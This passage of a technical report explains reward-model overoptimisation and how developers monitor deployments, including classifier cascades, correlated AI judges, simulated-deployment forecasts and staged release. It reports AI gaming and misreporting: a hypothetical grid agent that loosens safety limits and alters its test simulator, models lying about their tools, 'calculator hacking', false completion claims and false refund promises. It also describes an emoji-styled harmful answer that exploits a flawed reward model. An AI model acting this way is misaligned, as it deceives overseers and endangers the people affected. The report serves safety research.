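The limit from the data applies however hard the developer optimises. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others, so picking a response outside the comparisons gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the compared responses suit a given request, and even a policy that knew their exact rewards could only pick the best of them. The same inequality, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of the KL divergence, limits the average gain from doing so to σ × √(2 × ln(1 + 2pM)).

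The table shows this data limit for σ = 1 and p = 1, with costs based on Lambert's figure of about a dollar per human comparison.

| Comparisons (M) | Cost | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | 4.5 |
| 1 million | $1 million | 5.4 |
| 100 million | $100 million | 6.2 |

Increasing the number of comparisons 10,000-fold raises the limit by a factor of about 1.4. If only one response in 1,000 suits a given request, the limit nearly doubles over the same range, from 2.5 to 4.9, but remains lower than in the first case throughout.

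The data also limit how many candidates are worth drawing. KL divergence under best-of-n grows roughly as ln n, so it reaches the data limit when n is a few times M. Aouad and colleagues construct a procedure that gets within a factor of about 1.4 of the largest possible gain when M is large. It uses the M comparisons to compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which gives their full ranking. The useful number of candidates therefore grows as a power of M, with an exponent between 1/2 and 1. With 10,000 comparisons, the best n could be anywhere from about 140 to about 54,000, so the theory determines it much less precisely than the gain.

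The model explains why gains stop, but not why true reward falls. A reward model that used the comparisons ideally would give every unlabelled response an average score, so optimising too hard against it would waste computation without lowering true reward. True reward falls when a reward model gives unfamiliar responses high scores that the data don't justify.

### Testing the law on real reward models

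Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n at many values of n and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

For the smallest proxies trained on clean labels, a formula based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward, and one based on ln M explained 99.0%. Formulas based on √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. This is strong evidence that the gains grow roughly with the logarithm of M, but weak evidence for √(ln M) over ln M. With clean labels, statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxy sizes and couldn't separate it from ln M for the smallest.

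The formulas are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. If they agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. A developer who bought a thousand times as much data, going from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million, would roughly repeat the gain already achieved, adding another 85% of that rise under the square-root formula and 111% under the other.

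The range of 97% to 99% that the paper's abstract gives for the fits covers only the clean labels. The researchers also trained proxies on noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones. For these proxies, the square-root formula explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, and ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest ones. The researchers suggest that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

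The good fit doesn't confirm the theory's explanation. None of the responses in the test had appeared in the training comparisons, so in the simplified model those comparisons would have been useless for choosing among them. Real reward models generalise from labelled responses to new ones, which the theory represents only crudely, through p. The gold scores also were not normally distributed for any of the four prompts the researchers examined.

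The experiment's design limits the result in other ways. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the trend combines the effects of more comparisons and more varied ones. They also fitted the height of the peak rather than the n at which it occurred. To imitate reinforcement learning, they reweighted the 8,192 responses, which can't produce a KL divergence above about 9 nats, while real training can go much further.

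### Why low average error is not enough

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on outputs like those in its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows that a reward model with a low average error can still lead to a bad policy when optimised. The paper calls a training distribution safe if every reward model whose average error on it is below a chosen limit, ε, leads to an acceptable policy when optimised. It proves that a distribution is unsafe whenever some bad policy's outputs make up less than a share ε of the training data.

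The proof constructs a reward model that is exactly right about everything except the bad policy's outputs, which it scores above all others. Those outputs are so rare in the training data that the mistake barely affects the average error, but optimisation selects them because they score highest.

The paper's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Its training data include harmful answers with low scores, but almost none with a cat emoji in place of every space. The numbers below are invented.

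| Reply to a dangerous request | Share of training data | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answer in plain text | 9.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer with emoji | 0.01% | 0 | 2 |

The average error is 0.0002, and the reward model scores a refusal above a harmful answer in 99.9% of pairs, but the reply it scores highest is harmful. If the base policy produces replies in the same proportions as the training data, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies that training produces the emoji version 1.6% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 71% of the time with a weight of 0.1.

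The paper proves a similar result for training with a KL penalty. If a bad reply becomes half as common in the training data, its score can be overestimated by twice as much without changing the average error. The extra score needed to overcome the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the reply's rarity. The overestimate for a sufficiently rare reply can therefore overcome any fixed penalty, as long as the base policy gives that reply a nonzero probability.

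Adding examples of the emoji style would fix this case, but there may be too many other styles to cover. If more than 1/ε bad policies have no outputs in common, the outputs of at least one must make up less than a fraction ε of the data, whatever data the developer collects. If the error limit ε is 0.001, just over 1,000 styles of harmful answer are enough for this to happen. Different languages, layouts and codes could easily provide that many.

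If every possible output has some probability in the training data, a low enough average error guarantees an acceptable policy. But the error limit has to shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest output. If that probability is one in a billion, and the developer will accept a loss of a tenth of the reward scale, the average error has to be below about one ten-billionth of the scale, which is too small for anyone to verify with ordinary tests.

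These are all worst-case results. A reward model that has learned to penalise harmful answers in several languages may well penalise harmful answers that contain emoji too, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce the faulty model. The researchers acknowledge that deep learning usually does better than the worst case. Still, the theorem means that a low average error can't prove that a reward model is safe to optimise.

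Developers can reduce overoptimisation by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's outputs, retraining the reward model and optimising again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this cycle with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation decreased from one round to the next, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimisation never disappeared. Starting each round from the base policy was the most reliable approach, though it left less freedom to optimise.

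### Tests that predict behaviour under optimisation

A better test would measure how a reward model behaves under optimisation, and the right test depends on the optimisation method. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models' accuracy in several subject areas, found that its scores predicted performance in best-of-n well. For reinforcement learning, a high score was necessary but not sufficient for good results, which also depended on the training set-up. The paper advises developers to copy the recipe behind a top-ranked reward model and adapt it to their own training, instead of using the finished model as it is.

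*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for the difference. It proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A base policy writes bad replies (true reward 0) 90% of the time, good replies (true reward 9) 5% of the time and excellent replies (true reward 10) 5% of the time. One reward model ranks the three types correctly but scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02. Another scores them 0, 3 and 2, placing good replies above excellent ones.

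| Method | Perfect ranking, tiny gaps | Wrong order at the top, large gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with a very large n | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Training with a penalty weight of 0.5 | 0.98 | 8.8 |

The table shows average true reward, which is 0.95 for the base policy. Training barely changes the policy when the gaps between scores are small compared with the penalty weight. Here the developer could fix this by multiplying the scores by a few hundred, but an accuracy test would not show that this was necessary.

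Tests for best-of-n should also compare answers to the same prompt. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit by Landesberg that used 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. A judge's overall correlation with the correct labels greatly overstated how useful it was for choosing among the four, because much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. A judge can have a high correlation by recognising that easy prompts get better answers than hard ones, even if it can't tell which answer to a given prompt is best.

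The highest-scored replies need particular attention. With 64 candidates, there is a 47% chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of the base policy's outputs, a region that contributes almost nothing to an ordinary average. Gui and colleagues propose an audit of this region that also suggests a limit on n:

1. Collect several candidates for each of many prompts, with true rewards, and divide the prompts into two halves.
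2. In one half, compare the average true reward of the top-scored candidates with the average of all candidates.
3. If the top-scored candidates are worse than average, use the same half to choose the best limit on n.
4. Check on the other half whether the limit improves the results.

The separate halves stop the developer from finding a fault by chance and then confirming it with the same data. The audit uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them can't change the result. Pairwise accuracy predicted where a limit would help about as well as the audit did, so the audit's advantage is that it also chooses the limit. The audit can't show what would happen with more candidates than the developer collected for each prompt.

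### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should make any one mistake less harmful. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

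The researchers tried three ways of combining the scores. An invented example with two candidate replies shows how they differ. An exploit that works on only the last reward model scores 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 6.0. An ordinary good reply scores 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.6.

| Combined score | Exploit | Good reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.84 | 2.50 | Exploit |
| Lowest score | 1.90 | 2.40 | Good reply |
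| Average minus half the variance | 1.59 | 2.50 | Good reply |

Like pessimistic selection, the last two rules give up some possible reward to avoid outputs with doubtful scores.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a gold reward model and up to 12,500 candidates. They ran the experiment with clean labels and again with a quarter of the labels wrong, because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. Taking the lowest score or subtracting a multiple of the variance prevented overoptimisation in both cases, but averaging did not prevent it with noisy labels. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved final performance by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

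In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

The gold reward model supplied all the labels in this experiment. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They also varied their reward models more, pretraining five language models from scratch with different random seeds and then fine-tuning each one five times on every task, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

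The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed much more on the highest-scored outputs. On both summaries and helpful dialogue, two reward models with different pretraining ranked different outputs first among 16 candidates more than half the time. When one model ranked an output first, models with the same pretraining also tended to score it too high, while models with different pretraining scored it much lower.

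Reward models that share pretraining start with the same internal representation of language. Fine-tuning adjusts that representation with the same comparisons, so the models tend to score unfamiliar outputs similarly. Using different pretraining seeds changes both the starting weights and the sample of text each model is trained on, so the models' scores are more likely to differ where the comparisons don't determine them.

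Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a larger reward model scored the best-of-n summary of a Reddit post above a summary from the original policy. The share was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with an ensemble of five that differed in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, ensembles whose members differed in pretraining also performed best, but evaluation with the larger reward model still showed some overoptimisation. Evaluation with a separate language model that hadn't learned from the same human preferences showed more.

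Pretraining five models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model five times. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews alternatives that need less compute, such as adding several scoring layers to one shared model, training a small set of additional weights for each member, or averaging the weights of several reward models into one. One study it cites found that small sets of additional weights were less prone to reward hacking than separate scoring layers on a shared model. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' results, since models with less in common are more likely to give different scores.

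### Errors that every reward model shares

Even Eisenstein and colleagues' most varied ensembles failed when all the members made the same mistake. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons, so the labellers had shown no clear preference for them. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer details to get wrong.

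Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining their scores couldn't help. Disagreement among the members is a useful warning for borderline outputs, but it is less reliable for outputs far from the training data, where all the members may wrongly extend the same pattern.

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. Suppose k reward models have errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of their average error is the same as that of this many independent models:

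k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, five reward models are worth 1.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than two.

They also prove a limit on how much the winner's score can overstate its quality in best-of-n, assuming that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. If v is the variance of the reward models' average error, the expected overestimate is at most √(2 × v × ln n), apart from any error that is the same for every reply to the request. Because n is inside a logarithm, a modest fall in variance allows many more candidates at the same limit. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five reward models have the same limit at about 2,150 candidates as one has at 100. An unlimited number of reward models would raise the 2,150 to 10,000.

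This calculation is optimistic for an exploit that every member overrates. The members can agree perfectly about a few outputs even when the correlation across all outputs is 0.5.

The developer also cannot find a shared error by examining the scores alone. If five reward models all overrate flat replies by 3 points, their scores are the same as if flat replies really were 3 points better. To detect the error, the developer needs an outside measure of quality, such as a careful human judgement or an exact check against the company's repair policy.

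An outside measure makes mistakes too, and they look like errors shared by the reward models. If a reviewer marks a good reply 2 points too low, all five reward models appear to overrate it by 2 points. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures with unrelated mistakes. The developer estimates the reward models' errors once against each measure, then calculates how the two sets of estimates vary together. Each measure's own mistakes appear in only one set, so they average out, while the reward models' errors appear in both. Two similar language models would be a poor pair of measures because their mistakes would probably be related.

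*Helping or Herding?* used five models from a single family. The later *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) combined language models from four developers. It asked each model whether a solution was correct and used the average log-probability of "Yes" as the reward for training a policy on school maths. Training was smoother with this average than with a single evaluator, but during long training accuracy still rose and then fell while the reward kept rising.

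Shared weaknesses may have caused this, but the evidence is not conclusive. The experiment also averaged the evaluators' scores, and averaging let one fooled member decide the winner in the example above. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so it changed over time. The experiment does show that a developer can't rely on using models from different companies.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy reward is close to the true reward on the base policy's outputs, a policy trained on the proxy gets nearly as much true reward as one trained on the true reward. This helps explain why averaging several reward models works, since averaging cancels their separate errors and so brings the proxy closer to the true reward. The benefit is limited because averaging doesn't cancel errors the models share, such as a bias against hedging learned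 from labellers who dislike it.

### Objectives for very capable agents

Chatbots and summarisers can exploit only the reward model errors that appear in their text. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that acts in the world and is extremely good at achieving the outcome it aims for. They argue that, to be safe for such an agent, a fixed objective that scores only outcomes would have to contain an impractical amount of information.

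The paper's definition of catastrophe starts from how well an agent could do if it knew nothing about its surroundings or what people want. A robot with random controls would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. The paper calls a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels.

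In a simple case, every outcome is either acceptable or not. Suppose there are a billion groups of outcomes, and circumstances determine which one the agent can reach. The agent finds out which group it is and brings about the highest-scoring outcome in it. The designer can't foresee which group this will be, so the objective has to give an acceptable outcome the highest score in most of them.

Let a be the chance that a given outcome is reachable, q the share of outcomes that are acceptable and v the required chance of an acceptable result. The objective then needs at least this many bits of information about what people want:

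(1/a) × [v × log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

The part in square brackets is the information needed for each group. If one outcome in 1,000 is acceptable and the designer wants an acceptable result at least half the time, each group needs about 4 bits, so a billion groups need about 4 billion bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons. With a million groups, 4 million comparisons might be enough, which is realistic.

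The size of the problem therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent that runs a company's software, and define an outcome as a complete future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. But picking out an acceptable outcome can take far less information than describing it in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is acceptable, picking one out takes about 10 bits, however long its full description is.

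The proof also relies on strong assumptions:

- The agent knows its environment and finds the best possible plan for its objective.
- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and never changes it.
- What people want is unrelated to what the agent can achieve.
- Learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other.

The last assumption is the least realistic, since a reward model is useful only because it generalises. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups of equally good outcomes. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same circumstances. If one can't be reached, the rest of its group probably can't be either, and the designer still has to plan for a huge number of groups. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future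 work.

Their other main result concerns agents whose abilities are limited by a KL penalty that keeps them close to the harmless, uninformed behaviour. They prove that, however little information the designer can provide, some combination of objective and penalty strength gives a better result than that behaviour alone. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It requires only the mild condition that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement or a way to find the right penalty, and with very little information the improvement could be tiny.

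An agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid illustrates both results. Suppose it is scored on how few power cuts occur and whether its code passes simulated safety tests. An agent that made random changes would rarely get one accepted. A moderately capable agent might fix some real faults. In Marklund and colleagues' scenario, a highly capable agent notices that most power cuts are protective shutdowns. It loosens the limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

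The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but couldn't list every such trick in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective while the agent works, with people commenting on what it does and the agent asking about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorem doesn't cover an objective that changes in this way, and they leave open when such updates would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

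## Monitoring a deployment for reward-model failures

Tests before release can't cover every request a service will receive, so developers also need to check outputs after delivery. The proxy reward is little help here, because it is highest on the outputs that the reward model overrates. The support assistant's false refund promises, for example, would raise its average score. Developers need another source of information, such as human judgement, users' complaints, measurable features of the text or a separate classifier.

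### Checking the score against human judgement

The most direct check is to have people judge a random sample of delivered replies. Only differences between reward model scores are meaningful, so reviewers should see each delivered reply beside a base policy reply to the same request, without knowing which is which. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the two scores into a predicted rate at which people will choose the delivered reply. If the predicted rate is 88% and reviewers choose the delivered reply 60% of the time, the reward model overrates the delivered replies. With 1,000 pairs, the 60% is accurate to within about three percentage points, and the judgements cost about $1,000 at Lambert's price.

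This audit reveals errors that affect a large share of outputs, and repeating it each month shows whether they are growing. It misses errors that the reviewers also make. Reviewers who also like confident replies will choose the unqualified reply about the free repair, unless the developer gives them the company's repair policy and time to read it.

Random sampling requires too many outputs to find rare failures. By the same calculation as the rule of three, a sample needs about 3/p outputs for a 95% chance of including at least one failure that occurs with probability p.

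| Failure rate | Outputs to review | Cost at $1 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $3 million |

A developer can find failures with fewer reviews by sampling more of the high-scored outputs, where optimisation tends to concentrate the reward model's errors. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million outputs, but always in the top-scored 1%. It then makes up one in 10,000 of that group, so reviewing 30,000 outputs from the group gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Part of the sample should still be drawn at random from all outputs, because some failures will have ordinary scores.

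AI judges are much cheaper, but using several of them adds less evidence than it seems to. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth only about 3.5 independent ones. In one example, all ten judged the same 100 pairs. The result was statistically significant when their judgements were counted as 1,000 separate votes (z = 2.03, with a threshold of 1.96), but not when they were counted as 100 pairs (z = 1.52).

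### Style, complaints and patterns of use

Counting features such as length, compliments or bullet points takes so little computation that a developer can do it for every output. Suppose replies average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 150. The average of 100,000 replies is accurate to within about one word, so a busy service could detect a 1% increase within a day. Counts like these can reveal ChatGPT's mentions of goblins or the fall in the share of Composer's replies that edited code. But somebody has to think of the feature first, and the count doesn't show whether a change is bad. For example, replies may be getting longer because customers are asking harder questions.

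A change that affects few outputs barely moves an average. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used 100 simulated streams of traffic to test monitors for detecting a new kind of attack on a safety classifier. The paper's monitor typically raised its first alarm when attacks had reached 11.5% of traffic, and a simpler monitor, which tracks changes in the distribution of the classifier's scores, did so at 13.4%. The paper's monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 streams where nothing had changed, while the simpler one raised none. Neither monitor would detect a failure that occurs once in a million outputs.

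Complaints can reveal a rare failure if users recognise it, but they are much less useful for failures that users enjoy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A post about the study, *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, reports severe cases in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. At those rates, a service with a million conversations a day would have 100 to 1,000 severe cases daily.

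Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm more thumbs-up ratings than average, according to The Decoder's *Daddy master guru Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency*. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore count many of these conversations as successes.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that lets Anthropic study many conversations without having people read them. AI models analyse the conversations and report general patterns to human analysts. Anthropic uses the system to look for unexpected problems when it launches new features and to check its other monitors. According to *What LLM Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Clio found groups of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifier had wrongly flagged and others that it had wrongly let through.

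Clio's privacy safeguards also limit what it can find. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that Clio removes private details and reports only general trends. Clio also leaves out groups below a minimum size, so a few false refund promises scattered among millions of conversations would probably never form a group large enough to report.

Many failures give no obvious sign. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classified 53% of 36 verifiable public AI incidents as silent. Infrastructure failures were usually noticed within minutes or hours, while faults in how developers evaluated a system could go unnoticed for months. The true share of silent failures may be higher, since unnoticed failures can't appear in a list of public incidents.

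### Running a classifier on every output

A classifier can check far more outputs than people can, but when failures are rare, most of its alerts are false. Suppose one output in a million is a failure, and a classifier catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. In a billion outputs, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 failures and raise about a million false alarms, so only one alert in about 1,100 would be real. At a minute per alert, checking them all would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

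The developer can send the flagged outputs to a second classifier. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, it keeps 810 of the 900 real failures and only about 1,000 of the million false alarms. Of the remaining alerts, 45% are real, and one person can check them all in about 30 hours.

Face detection software has long used such cascades. *Robust Real-time Extraction of Fiducial Facial Feature Points using Haar-like Features* (2015) gives the example of 15 stages that each keep at least 99.5% of faces and pass up to half of the other image regions. Together they keep about 93% of faces and pass about three in 100,000 other regions. Each stage has to be permissive because later stages can remove a false alarm but can't recover a rejected face.

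A cascade also saves computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons. In one version, a small classifier checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a classifier that uses roughly three times as much computation. The larger classifier therefore adds about 30% to the small one's computation, compared with 300% if it ran on all traffic.

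A later version starts with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the language model already produces while writing. The researchers ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05%. An earlier Anthropic system had refused 0.38%. On a billion outputs, those rates would mean 500,000 flags and 3.8 million refusals. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar system, with a probe followed by a more compute-intensive language model.

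An overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of users. An earlier Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions in a general chemistry test but 26% in a much harder one, so a chemist would have far more legitimate requests refused than the average user. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

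How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on the action each alert triggers. If acting on a real failure saves b and acting on a false alarm costs c, acting on every alert saves money overall when the share of alerts that are real exceeds c / (b + c). Suppose withdrawing a false refund promise saves $50 and withdrawing a harmless reply costs 50 cents. Acting on every alert is then worthwhile if more than about 1% of alerts are real. The two-stage system easily exceeds that threshold, but only 0.09% of the single classifier's alerts are real.

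Some uses can tolerate a very imprecise monitor. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), a monitor's alert made a language model reconsider a step in its reasoning. In some configurations, the monitor could be wrong more than 70% of the time and still improve accuracy overall. However, when two of the four models reconsidered a correct step, only 53% and 58% of their sound solutions remained correct.

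### When both stages make the same mistake

The improvement from 0.09% to 45% depends on the two classifiers making independent mistakes. If they share mistakes, a harmless output that fools one is likely to fool the other. With a false-alarm rate of f for each classifier and a correlation of φ between their false alarms, the chance that both flag a harmless output is:

f² + φ × f × (1 − f)

When f is 0.001, the first term is one in a million, so even a small correlation makes the second term much larger than the first. The table applies the formula to the billion outputs in the example, assuming the same correlation between the classifiers' mistakes on real failures.

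| Correlation | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 811 | 11,000 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 819 | 101,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.39 | 845 | 391,000 | 0.2% |

A correlation of 0.1 is enough to push the system below the 1% standard for withdrawing false refund promises. The number of real failures flagged rises slightly, because both classifiers tend to catch the same ones.

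The last row uses a correlation between AI judges that Kohli (2026) measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one statement followed from another, for 1,000 pairs of statements. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The judges' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula that Afrin and Shihab used for reward models, nine such judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

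Many of those questions were hard enough for people to disagree about, and each judge was wrong on about a third of them. The errors of two classifiers that rarely raise false alarms could be much less correlated, so a developer should measure the correlation on their own traffic. Using better models may not reduce it, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

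Stages that use different kinds of information are more likely to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate classifier picked up partly different signals, and that combining them could work better than using either alone.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared two ways to catch AI agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. When each method flagged 10% of the agents' runs, the best AI judge caught 13% of the false claims, while a much simpler detector based on the structure of the run caught 72%. The judges tended to accept plain statements of success, whatever the outcome. Reward models have a similar bias towards confident answers, so such a judge would be a poor monitor for a policy that has learned to sound confident.

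The simple detector's results also depended on how common the false claims were. Half its flags were correct, which implies that about 7% of runs contained a false claim. If false claims occurred in one run in a million, the same detector would raise about 54 million false alarms in a billion runs.

### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can also use past traffic to forecast how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

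1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of failure, and use an AI grader to count the known kinds.
4. After release, run the same grader on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers removed identifying information and included only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not apply to either.

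The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure in GPT-5.4, finalising their forecasts after its release but before looking at the results. The table shows some of the forecasts' largest successes and errors, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about its tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
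| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real service, which OpenAI could fix. If the test set-up had matched the real service exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

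Across all 20 kinds, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates had barely changed. The forecasts were more useful for rates that did change. Of the 11 rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, eight ended up closer to the forecast than to the previous rate.

When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified 99–100% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of simulated conversations and about 5% of real ones. This makes it less likely that the new model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

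Finding new kinds of failure requires a large sample. With about 700,000 replies, the researchers could expect to find any new failure that occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies. The rule of three would give a limit of about one in 230,000, but they used a weaker limit because they assumed that a failure had to appear at least ten times to be noticed, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. A failure just below their limit could still occur almost 29,000 times in a billion replies. They also say that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

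Outside researchers can try the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. On average, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for forecasts from recent private traffic.

For agents, the simulation also has to imitate the files and services the agent uses, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model write the responses from these files and services. When that model had access to the original conversation and a copy of the code, an AI judge could not reliably tell the simulated runs from real ones.

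### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can give a new version to a small share of users first, which limits the number of failures while the developer gathers evidence. If the two-stage classifier catches 81% of failures, and reviewers check every alert and find no real failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3.7 divided by the number of outputs screened. The 3.7 is the 3 from the rule of three divided by 0.81.

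| Stage | Outputs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures to expect in the next stage at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of traffic for one day | 10,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 37 |
| 1% of traffic for one day | 100,000 | 1 in 27,000 | 148 |
| 10% of traffic for four days | 4 million | 1 in 1.1 million | 9 a day |

The last column is 3.7 times the factor by which outputs grow from one stage to the next. Going straight from 10,000 outputs to all ten million could produce about 3,700 failures on the first day.

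Reviewers would have little to check. Independent classifiers would raise about four false alarms across the 4 million outputs. With a correlation of 0.1, they would raise about 400, and checking those is still much easier than reading 3 million outputs.

The calculation assumes that the classifiers catch 81% of every kind of failure, but they may catch none of a kind that didn't exist when the developer trained them. It also assumes that the first users resemble later ones. Each stage also has to last long enough for harm to become visible. If customers discover an invalid booking only when they travel, a one-day trial will miss the error however many outputs it covers.

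The developer should decide before release what will trigger a return to the previous version. For a failure that must not happen even once, a single confirmed case is enough. For failures whose harms add up, the trigger has to allow for random variation. Suppose the old version fails on average ten times in 100,000 outputs, and the developer will withdraw the new one if it fails at least 20 times in the same number. If the failure rate hasn't changed, the chance of a mistaken withdrawal is only about 0.3%. If the rate has doubled, the developer would withdraw the new version only 53% of the time. With a million outputs and a threshold of 130 failures, the developer would almost certainly detect the doubling, and mistaken withdrawals would still be rare.

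Checking more often makes a mistaken withdrawal more likely. A developer who applied the 20-failure trigger to 20 kinds of failure every day for two weeks would have about a 62% chance of at least one. Real failure rates also vary more than chance would explain. Williams and colleagues found that rates often changed more during a single model's release than from one model to the next, though changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. Keeping a small control group on the old version would help show whether the new version caused a rise in failures, because a change in what people ask would affect both groups.

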